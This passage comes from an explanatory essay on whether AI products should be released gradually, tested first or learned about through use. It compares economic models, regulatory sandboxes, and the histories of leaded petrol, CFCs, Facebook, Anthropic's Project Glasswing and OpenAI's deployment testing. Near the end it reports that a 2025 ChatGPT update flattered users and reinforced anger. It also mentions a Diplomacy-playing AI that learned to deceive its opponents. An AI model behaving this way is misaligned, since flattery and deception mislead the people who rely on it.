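Finding a gap also doesn't prove that AI caused it. Higher interest rates, for instance, may have led employers to hire fewer beginners. If the planner has a 50% chance of both noticing a harm and tracing it to the product, the limit in the two-year example falls from 49% to 40%. False alarms, which Gans leaves out of the model, would further reduce the value of early release, because the planner would sometimes withdraw a harmless product.

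A government may also know about a harm and fail to act. In his column, Gans cites leaded petrol, which brought large benefits but poisoned people and was eventually banned. It went on sale in the United States in 1923 and doctors warned about the lead within a few years, but the ban for road vehicles took effect only in 1996. Gans also says that there is no simple regulatory solution to the damage social media may do to children's mental health, because the platforms are everywhere. This fits poorly with his model, in which a product is, from the start, either easy or impossible to withdraw. In practice, wide use can reveal a harm and also make the product harder to give up.

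### What AI developers learn by shipping

Some AI developers also argue that they learn about safety by releasing their models. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) describes iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. It argues that this works because AI improves gradually, so each model is a good guide to the next. If progress came in one large jump, it says, people would have to treat each model with more caution than its apparent power justified. OpenAI says it applied that extra caution in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse.

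Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later led its policy research, disputes this account. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage said the company released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, so its caution was already a form of iterative deployment. He feared the new account would create a burden of proof under which a company keeps shipping unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. In Gans's model, the planner withdraws a harmful product at the first sign of harm, so a company that waits for overwhelming evidence loses much of the benefit of learning early.

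Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a different objection. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and changes are small, but that some of OpenAI's systems might differ greatly from their predecessors. After a large change, a long period without problems in the old model is weak evidence about the new one. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive.

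OpenAI has since found a way to use past conversations to test new models before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how researchers took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, without identifying details, and replaced the old model's reply with one from a newer model. They then counted how often the newer model misbehaved. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, they recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before its release. Across all the models in the study, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the prediction might be 15 in 100,000.

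Replaying past conversations is lab learning that depends on earlier learning by doing, because the conversations come from past users. It also gives an established developer an advantage over outsiders, since the average error was a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data and 2.44 with a public collection of conversations. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and people may use a more capable model differently. Because it simulates only one reply at a time, it also can't measure how months of conversation affect a person.

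OpenAI learns partly from using its models internally before public release. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods revealed faults that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, improved the tests and safeguards, and then restored limited use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) likewise places closely monitored internal use between research and public release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), also from OpenAI, says that structured safety documentation should be required even earlier, before a frontier training run continues. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

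OpenAI earns money by releasing models, but its claim that use reveals faults is credible because the faults it describes are in its own product. The accounts mostly concern model behaviour, which a developer can see in its own records within days. Those records don't show harm to pupils' writing skills or young people's job prospects, so developers' experience is weak evidence that society would notice such harms quickly.

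### Who bears the cost of learning

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". Gans's planner adds up everyone's gains and losses without regard to who bears them. In the reversible example with a 40% chance of harm, release is worth 0.34 units on average. But if the AI is harmful, the people affected in the first year lose 2 units, and the planner then withdraws it, leaving no later gains to compensate them. A government could insure them by taxing many AI products to pay for the damage done by the few harmful ones. This would answer the complaint about unfair losses, but not the complaint that the public never consented.

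Gans points out that countries can also learn from what happens elsewhere, so they tend to experiment too little overall. A small country might do best to wait a year and watch its neighbours, even if the world as a whole would gain from early release. His argument doesn't cover the risk that AI kills everyone, because nobody would be left to use the lesson. He also leaves out the concentration of economic and political power, because he doubts that either tests or use would teach governments much about how to deal with it.

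### From wide release to small experiments

Gans is more cautious in the Project Syndicate column than in the 2023 interview. He accepts that many consequences of AI will be unforeseeable and hard to reverse, but he calls the apparent choice between AI and no AI a "false dilemma." He asks for more small-scale experiments and continual research to identify harms as soon as they appear.

His formal model supports small experiments less well than it might seem to. If the planner can withdraw the AI, the best choice in the model is to release it to everyone or not at all. In the example where release is irreversible, the best partial release covers at least 41% of the economy. This is because he assumes that the chance of detecting harm equals the share of people using the AI, so a trial in 5% of schools would have only a 5% chance of revealing it. A well-designed trial could have a much better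 chance, because researchers can compare pupils who use the tutor with similar pupils who don't.

Suppose a trial in 5% of schools has an 80% chance of revealing harm within a year. If the chance of harm is 40% and the ministry can withdraw the tutor, the trial is worth 0.39 units and full release 0.34. If the ministry cannot withdraw it, the trial is worth 0.36, while under Gans's original assumption it would be best not to release the tutor at all. If the ministry puts the chance of harm at 30% and can easily withdraw the tutor, it should still release it to everyone. Full release is then worth 0.73 and the trial 0.53, because the trial keeps most pupils from a product that is probably good. Guerreiro and colleagues, who favour such a trial, also note that a company and its regulator may disagree about the risk.

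## The case for a limited trial followed by a decision

Honest and well-informed people can disagree about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, considers such fears overblown. Guerreiro and colleagues, economists at UCLA, Northwestern University and the Bank of Portugal, argue that a policy has to work even when a developer and its regulator disagree in this way. In the May 2026 version of their model, the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. They recommend that the regulator let a limited number of people use a risky product and then either approve it for everyone or withdraw it.

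### When to release at once

The model has two periods, the short run and the long run, and one developer that can sell an AI product to some or all of *N* households. Each user gains *v*, net of any harm they expect the product to do to them. The developer has no competitors, so it can charge all of *v*.

Each user also creates an externality, an expected harm of σ² (sigma squared) to every household, so total harm grows with the number of users. The developer suffers χ (chi) times as much harm as a household.

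The model treats harm as the square of a random error that is zero on average. Expected harm therefore equals the variance of the error, σ², which is why Guerreiro and colleagues call σ² "uncertainty". More uncertainty about a product always raises its expected harm, because the model treats any unexpected effect on outsiders as harmful.

The developer gains *v* from one more user and loses χσ². A planner acting for society also gains *v*, but subtracts the harm to all *N* households as well as to the developer. Each therefore releases the product to everyone at once if

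*developer: χσ² ≤ v*

*planner: (N + χ)σ² ≤ v*

With 100 households, χ = 1 and *v* = 10, the developer releases the product to everyone if σ² is at most 10. The planner does so only if σ² is at most 10/101, or about 0.10. This gap exists even if both have the same estimate of the harm. An optimistic developer also estimates a lower σ² than the planner does, which makes an early release even more likely.

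Users normally restrain the developer a little, because they pay less for a product they expect to harm them. But some users don't notice the harm, like a pupil who enjoys an AI tutor and never learns to write. Suppose the product seems worth 15 to such users but does them 5 units of harm. They will pay 15, so the developer's limit rises from 10 to 15, while the planner's stays at about 0.10.

### How large the trial should be

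If the planner's estimate is above its limit, a full release would do more harm than good on average. A trial may still be worthwhile because it can show that the product is better than expected. In the model, a trial with *m* users yields information with probability

*(m/κ)^α*

Here κ (kappa) is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something, and α (alpha), which is less than 1, determines how much the first few users reveal. With κ = 10 and α = 0.5, a trial with ten users always yields information, and one with 2.5 users does so half the time.

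Suppose the planner expects each user to cause 20 units of harm in total, or about 0.2 per household. Each trial user then causes society an average net loss of 10 units. Suppose also that the planner believes there is a 10% chance the product is harmless, that the trial shows for certain whether it is, and that both periods count equally. The table shows the value of trials of different sizes.

| Users in the first period | Chance of learning the truth | Expected loss in the first period | Expected gain in the second period | Total |
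|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 32% | 10 | 32 | 22 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 71% | 50 | 71 | 21 |
| 10 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 100% | 1,000 | 100 | −900 |

The best trial covers 2.5% of the population, even though it has only an even chance of teaching the planner anything. The general formula for the best size is

*m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))*

up to a maximum of κ. Λ (lambda) is the benefit-cost ratio, meaning the expected later gain per household if the trial yields information, divided by the expected loss per trial user. In the example it is 1/10, or 0.1.

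If left alone, the developer in this example would sell to all 100 households immediately instead of running a trial, because its share of the harm is only about 0.2 per user, compared with a price of 10.

The case for a limited trial depends heavily on the assumption that α is less than 1, which makes the first few users especially informative. Gans's assumption that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to use corresponds to α = 1 and κ = *N*. With those values, each trial user in the example would still lose society 10 units but add only 1 unit of expected later gain, so no trial would be worthwhile. The two models therefore differ mainly in how much information they assume a small trial provides, which researchers could measure for a particular product. Guerreiro and colleagues also leave out the fixed cost of setting up a trial. If that cost were more than 25 units in this example,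 the planner would neither test nor release the product.

### Why taxes fall short

Economists usually propose a Pigouvian tax for harm to third parties. In the model, if the developer and the regulator had the same beliefs, a tax equal to the actual harm would give the developer the same gains and losses as society. The developer would then choose the trial with 2.5 users on its own.

An optimistic developer expects to pay little tax. If it thinks the harm is a quarter of what the regulator expects, it expects to pay about 5 per user and keep the other 5, so it releases the product to everyone. If the regulator was right, the developer later pays far more than it expected, but only after the harm has happened. Limited liability, which caps what a company can lose, makes this problem worse.

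The regulator could instead tax each sale according to its own estimate of the expected harm. A tax of about 20 on a product that sells for 10 stops an immediate full release. But the developer may still accept a loss on a trial in the hope of winning approval later, and its optimism again affects how large a trial it wants. Suppose the developer puts the chance that the product is harmless at 20%, while the regulator puts it at 10%. The developer's benefit-cost ratio is then 0.2 instead of 0.1, and it wants to test on 10 users instead of 2.5. By the regulator's estimates, the larger trial eliminates the entire gain of 25 units that the smaller one would have produced.

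An extra charge on optimistic developers would correct this, but the regulator cannot observe what a developer believes. If it asks, every developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, because pessimists pay less. A company's warnings about its own product would then be weak evidence. A single charge based on the average developer removes the need to ask, but it is too low for the most optimistic developers and too high for others.

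### Why a cap on users works

The regulator can instead allow at most 2.5 users in the first period. Every developer that is at least as optimistic as the regulator wants at least that many, so they all sell up to the cap. In the second period, the regulator approves the product for everyone if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and otherwise withdraws it. Society gets the best outcome possible in the model, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

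"Best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right that the product has a 20% chance of being harmless, a trial with 10 users would be worth about 122 units and the regulator's smaller trial only about 81. Excessive caution would then lose about 41 units, much less than the 900 lost from a full release if the regulator is right. The regulator must also estimate κ and α, and nobody has measured either for the effects of an AI product on society.

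Guerreiro and colleagues accept that a tax on actual harm can work well if developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment. They think the American reliance on lawsuits suits those conditions, and that the European Union's approach, which combines bans on some high-risk uses with regulatory sandboxes, is closer to their own scheme.

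### When a trial cannot be undone or is too small

Guerreiro and colleagues find that if nobody can reverse a release, the scheme reduces to a single decision. The regulator permits the product if (*N* + χ)σ² is at most *v* and otherwise forbids it. They represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight (β = 0), so anything learned in the first period comes too late to affect the decision.

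This seems too strict for many products. Suppose the trial users can never give the product up, but the regulator can still keep it from everyone else. In the example, a trial on 0.6% of the population would then be worth about 12 units, roughly half as much as the best reversible trial. A trial would lose all its value only if the product spread beyond the trial users, as a computer virus or a published AI model can.

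Some harms appear only when most people use a product. An AI tutor might lead universities to stop trusting school grades if most schools used it, but not if only forty did. The model assumes instead that each user does the same damage whether there are two users or a hundred, so a small trial can measure the damage from a full release. If a trial had to include all 100 households to be certain of yielding information, the best trial size in the example would fall from 2.5 users to 0.25. A trial of that size would have a 5% chance of yielding information and would be worth 2.5 units instead of 25.

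In the model, the regulator knows when a trial has yielded no information and keeps its old beliefs. In practice, an education ministry sees only that nothing went wrong, and may approve the tutor even though the trial could never have revealed the harm. Giving the tutor to every school in one town would help reveal effects on local teachers and classrooms, but not effects on university admissions across the country.

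### Limits that change as the regulator learns

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone sees the result of the trial. In practice, a company often learns more about its product than the regulator does. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, revised November 2025), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator that doesn't know what the company will learn, or how quickly. They look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the company turns out to know.

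The proposed solution is an adaptive sandbox. The company may develop or deploy its technology up to a limit without paying extra tax, but may not go beyond that limit. The regulator raises or lowers the limit as its own information changes.

Below the limit, the company can act on its private knowledge. The company is more willing to take risks than the regulator, so any news bad enough to make the company stop would also have made the regulator stop. At the limit, the regulator ignores the company's optimism because it cannot tell whether the company has strong evidence of safety or has become slightly more hopeful.

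Koh and Sanguanmoo consider slight but growing hope, which they call "weak optimism", especially dangerous. Suppose a company will expand if it puts the chance of disaster below 50%, while the regulator would require less than 20%. If months without a disaster lower the company's estimate from 45% to 43% and then 41%, it keeps expanding, although a regulator with the same information would have stopped it at the start. In their model, a company that learns a little but faces no firm limit can do more harm than one that learns nothing. They apply this reasoning to Sam Altman's case for iterative deployment at OpenAI.

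The technology in their model is irreversible, but a limit still helps because the regulator can refuse the next step. This supports trials of products that the first users cannot give up, provided no one else is locked in. Their rule also gives the company no reason to stall in the hope of a looser limit, because if the company stops early, the regulator concludes that the technology has already gone far enough.

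The drawback of the guarantee is that even a company with excellent private evidence of safety must wait at the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo doubt that planning for the worst case is often a good guide to policy, but they defend it for risky technologies. The limit can rise only as fast as the regulator learns, and they concluded in the 2024 version of their paper that expertise within the regulator is important.

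### How real sandboxes have performed

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first regulatory sandbox, for new financial products, in 2015, and more than 50 countries have since copied it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite these schemes as precedents. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, is much more skeptical in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). She reviewed ten years of evidence and found that it mainly covers the benefits to participating companies.

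In the best-known study, economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the British sandbox helped young firms raise capital. They acknowledged that investors might simply treat admission as a stamp of approval, and warned that their results did not show a gain for society overall. For AI, the more important question is whether sandboxes helped regulators catch harmful products before wide release, and Allen found no data showing whether they did.

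Canada's experience regulating cryptocurrency trading platforms is discouraging. Allen cites research by the law professor Doug Sarro, who found that regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one from ordinary securities trading or had already seriously harmed customers. They also kept using their sandbox rules long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. The temporary trial had in effect become permanent, without the clear final decision that Guerreiro and colleagues call for.

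Sandboxes are also expensive to run. In a 2019 report for a United Nations adviser, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources needed. The report concluded that regulators could settle most questions without a live trial. An attempt to run trials across several countries attracted 38 applications, of which nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing.

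Some of Allen's objections apply less to the trial that Guerreiro and colleagues propose in their model. Financial sandboxes are voluntary and usually relax existing rules, so they attract firms that want an exemption and reveal little about other firms. The proposed trial is compulsory and restricts a product that the developer could otherwise sell freely. Allen's worry about regulatory capture applies to both, because officials who have chosen a company, advised it and learned about the technology from its staff may start to want it to succeed.

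Trials of self-driving cars offer a clearer example of a decision. Guerreiro and colleagues point to American and German pilot programmes that confine the cars to particular areas and conditions. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. Within about three weeks the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, while its competitor Waymo kept operating. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which shows how much a regulator may depend on what the company tells it. But a crash is easy to notice and trace to one company, unlike a slow decline in pupils' writing.

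A trial can also affect public trust. Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) describes research in Singapore in which people were more willing to use autonomous systems if they trusted the government to oversee them. That trust is useful for adoption, but it isn't evidence that the systems were safe.

### Project Glasswing

Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would limit a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing as such a trial. On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that it would give only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that the model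 might be used in cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their defences.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* reported that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic had no plans to make the preview generally available.

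By 22 May the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the newer model had rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

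The trial also showed that people could not repair flaws as fast as the model found them. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some of the reports were recent, but several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A laboratory test could have measured how well the model finds flaws, but probably not how long volunteers would take to repair them. The slow repairs mattered for the release decision because attackers can exploit a known flaw until users install the repair.

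On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed the robust safeguards needed for a general release. It also expected many other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, so a long trial would have protected the public only until a competitor released one.

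One week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, though it had initially considered Mythos too dangerous to release (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). The public version, Fable 5, passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. Selected Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions. Later that month, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

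The episode supports the idea of a staged release, but it differs from the economic model. Anthropic already knew that Mythos could do harm, and used the trial partly to reduce that harm by giving defenders a head start. The participants were mostly organisations that attackers might target, so their experience revealed little about how the general public would misuse Mythos. Anthropic then gave the public a restricted version and trusted users a more capable one, which may be better than either full approval or withdrawal if the restrictions hold.

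No regulator had required the trial. In Guerreiro and colleagues' economic model, a developer runs a trial if it expects to suffer enough of the harm itself, which can explain why a company might choose one voluntarily. Anthropic might have suffered a great deal if criminals had used its AI model to attack a hospital or a bank. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published by Just Security in April, argues that governments should not have to rely on such restraint, because the next company may choose differently. It calls for regulators to have the power to test a model and stop its release.

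Limiting access also proved difficult. Just Security cites reports from April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* warned that the restricted release concentrated power and risk in one company and gave thieves more reason to steal the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. A developer that publishes the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with a model in January 2025, cannot limit a trial to chosen users or withdraw the model afterwards.

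## Which harms can be found before release

Testing before release is useful only if it can reveal the harms that matter, and some critics doubt that it can for AI. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that researchers can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, whereas a language model can receive an almost endless variety of requests and its developers cannot predict every answer. Lyons takes the point from Bronwyn Howell, a colleague at the American Enterprise Institute. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that managing known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody can know about beforehand. She accepts that people will suffer some harm while society learns, and wants governments to concentrate on ways to remedy it, such as insurance.

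This argument combines several problems, and some of them are much harder for a tester than others.

### Why tests miss harms

Sometimes nobody has thought of the harm. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws on a century of case studies, calls this ignorance. It goes further than Knight's uncertainty because people cannot list all the possible outcomes. One of the agency's examples is DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women. The harm to their children came as a complete surprise, and a study of the mothers' own health would not have revealed it. AI developers face a similar problem because they see only the abilities they test for. The legal scholar Noam Kolt mentions an AI system trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy that unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents.

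Other harms come from how people respond to a product. In a 2024 podcast interview with James Pethokoukis, Howell gave the example of the man who had to walk with a flag in front of early motor cars. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of the car, so they were unprepared for fast traffic once the flag was gone. No test of the car would have shown this. Kolt thinks the largest risks from AI will also come from the interaction of technology, organisations and culture, not from a single product.

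People also use products in ways the developer never intended. Kolt notes that software for discovering medicines can help design chemical weapons. Howell points out that a drug company has contracts with the firms that handle its product, while an AI developer may have no control over what others build with its model. Testers can imitate criminals, but there are far fewer of them and they have only weeks instead of years.

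Finally, some harms take longer to appear than any test lasts. An AI tutor might weaken pupils' writing only after three years.

Designing a test is impossible only when nobody knows what harm to look for. An education ministry already knows that pupils might not learn to write, and it knows how to measure writing, but it lacks the time and a suitable group of pupils to run the test. Lyons overlooks this difference when he asks how a government could certify a model as safe if developers cannot eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. Before a model is sold, testers can measure how often it hallucinates, even if nobody can reduce the rate to zero.

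Lyons also praises Anthropic for discovering in its own tests that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws. This example shows that tests can reveal a serious danger before release, so Lyons's remaining objection is to governments running them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his best-known summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but could not have predicted air pollution or dependence on oil. Today these effects are obvious, but roads, suburbs and jobs depend on the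 car.

Gans models the same dilemma mathematically, using an AI that nobody can withdraw and that reveals its harm only through use. He concluded that it should be released only partially, or not at all if the risk was high enough. Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he favoured keeping several technologies available and building many small units instead of a few very large ones.

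Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, finds a weakness in this advice. Flexibility costs money, because a school that keeps its old textbooks and some lessons without the AI tutor pays for two systems. To know whether that is worthwhile, the school needs some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can predict. Croy concludes that foresight is a matter of degree. People could predict much more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908, because by 1990 they had decades of experience with cars.

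Croy's own subject, computer tutors, partly supports his view. He quotes the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who predicted in 1979 that by 2020 or soon after, pupils would hold intimate dialogues with a sophisticated computer tutor. Suppes was right almost to the year, but he was predicting what the product would do, which is easier than predicting how years of use would affect pupils.

### Leaded petrol: a harm that people foresaw

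Scientists foresaw the harm from leaded petrol almost as soon as the additive existed. Researchers at General Motors discovered in December 1921 that a lead compound stops engines from knocking. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, describes warnings to the company from experts at MIT, Harvard and Yale before sales began in February 1923. The US Public Health Service also asked about the danger. Thomas Midgley, the chemist in charge, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Collingridge includes lead in petrol in his list of things nobody could have anticipated in 1908, which is true but misleading, because the additive had not yet been discovered.

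The studies that followed were poor, although everyone knew what to look for. General Motors paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to expose animals to exhaust fumes, and controlled when and how the bureau published the results. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead poisoning, complained that the experimenters had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. Meanwhile, workers who made the additive were hallucinating and dying. The companies answered that drivers would be exposed to it only in diluted form.

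At a government conference in May 1925, the health official Emery Hayhurst argued that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisoning from leaded petrol. He was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive. His argument, like the education ministry's after a quiet year, depends on how likely the harm was to become visible in that time. If slow poisoning had a 5% chance of being noticed within 27 months, the quiet period should have lowered a 50% estimate of harm only to about 49%. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Yandell Henderson of Yale had predicted in April 1925 that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

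The Surgeon General then appointed an expert committee. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that its study lasted seven months and covered 252 people, including drivers, garage workers and factory workers. To estimate the general public's exposure, the committee relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which about 70% of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. Kovarik explains that this was wrong because lead builds up inside an engine only at first, and the test ran for only 1,000 hours. When independent researchers measured city air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than the committee had estimated.

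In *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) found no good grounds for a ban. But they warned that widespread use might create very different conditions, that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and that the investigation must not lapse. The Public Health Service never continued it, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive.

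Wide use did not reveal the harm during those decades, partly because it left researchers without unexposed people to compare with the victims. Robert Kehoe, the industry's chief scientist, first compared workers who handled the additive with other men in the same plant, who were breathing lead too. He then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead in them and in their utensils, and concluded that lead in the body was natural. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist, showed that it was not. While trying to measure the age of the Earth, he had found that lead contaminated everything in his laboratory, including his hair. By the early 1970s American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

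Leaded petrol is therefore poor evidence for relying on use to reveal a product's harms. A longer, independent study before sale could have corrected the worst errors, although it might have missed the subtle effects on children's intelligence. One doctor at the conference wanted the companies to withhold the product until somebody had shown that it was not poisonous. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls regulation based on this principle "approval regulation".

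### CFCs: a harm that almost nobody could have foreseen

Midgley also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases later used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs were safer than the chemicals they replaced and would have passed any ordinary safety test. That makes their case very different from leaded petrol, although *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, treats both as the same error of adopting an unproven technology without regard to the consequences. CFCs seemed harmless because they hardly reacted with anything. In 1973 James Lovelock, the scientist who had measured them in the atmosphere, wrote that their presence there "constitutes no conceivable hazard", as the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* recounts.

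That stability made CFCs dangerous, because they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, and the Environment & Society Portal's *Hypothesis that CFCs damage ozone layer* credits them with overturning the belief that the gases were harmless. The European Environment Agency says that before then nobody had appreciated even the possibility of an ozone hole, though according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, scientists had worried in 1970 and 1971 that supersonic airliners might damage the ozone layer. Still, nobody could have expected a regulator in the 1930s to test a refrigerator gas for this effect.

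The discovery was only partly a case of learning by doing. Decades of use put CFCs into the air, where Lovelock could measure them, but Molina and Rowland recognised the danger from chemistry and calculation. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Waiting for visible damage would have delayed the ban by those seven years.

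The agency thinks regulators could have been more careful with CFCs even without knowing that they damaged ozone, because CFCs were new, lasted a very long time and spread everywhere. Anyone could have deduced that if a problem appeared, it would take many years to go away. A regulator can also ask how far an AI product will spread and whether anyone can get it back. An AI model whose weights are public can spread anywhere, and nobody can get it back.

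These questions would also delay many harmless products, and case studies of disasters do not show how many. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* distinguishes harms that nobody could have foreseen from warnings that people ignored, but the agency chose its cases because something had gone wrong. A fair test would include warnings that proved mistaken. Needleman and Gee mention that the agency warned about head cancer from mobile phones in 2007, 2009 and 2011. A 2024 systematic review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

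### Facebook: a harm that release revealed

In his Project Syndicate column, Gans separates harms people can already identify from those nobody can foresee. His example of an unforeseeable harm is social media's possible effect on children's mental health. The best evidence on social media and mental health comes from slightly older users. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied the arrival of Facebook at American colleges.

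Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, expanded to other colleges in stages, and opened to the general public in September 2006. The economists combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with a large student health survey that had been running since before Facebook existed. They compared changes in mental health over time. If mental health worsened by three points at a college that had just received Facebook and by one point at a similar college still waiting for it, they would attribute two points to Facebook. This comparison removes the effect of any permanent difference between the colleges and any trend that affected them all.

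Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile of poor mental health to about the 53rd. The economists estimate that this is about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The harm grew with longer exposure, and students became more likely to report that poor mental health was hurting their academic work. The evidence suggests that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

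This would have been hard to predict in 2004. *Internet Paradox*, a 1998 study by Robert Kraut and colleagues, had linked internet use to loneliness and depression, but most of those effects had disappeared when the researchers followed up with the same people. A laboratory test would not have helped much, because Facebook matters to a student only when friends use it too.

But the study does not show that Facebook had to be released to everyone before this harm could be found. It depended on comparing colleges that had Facebook with colleges that did not yet have it, which became impossible once everyone had access. A trial would have needed about 33 colleges with Facebook and 33 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. This assumes that 200 students at each college answered the survey and that 1% of the variation in mental health lay between colleges. Such a trial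 would be large, but its 66 colleges are far fewer than 775.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin also depended on a survey that asked about depression for reasons unrelated to Facebook. A trial that measured only what Facebook's designers were worried about might have missed the harm. Broad measurements that begin before a product arrives therefore offer some protection against harms nobody has thought of. But they work only if someone looks at the results, and the study appeared in print 18 years after Facebook opened at Harvard.

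### What AI tests have missed and found

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced anger and doubt. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, among other changes, it had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

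The update had done well in automated tests before release, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release specifically checked for flattery. OpenAI went ahead with the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

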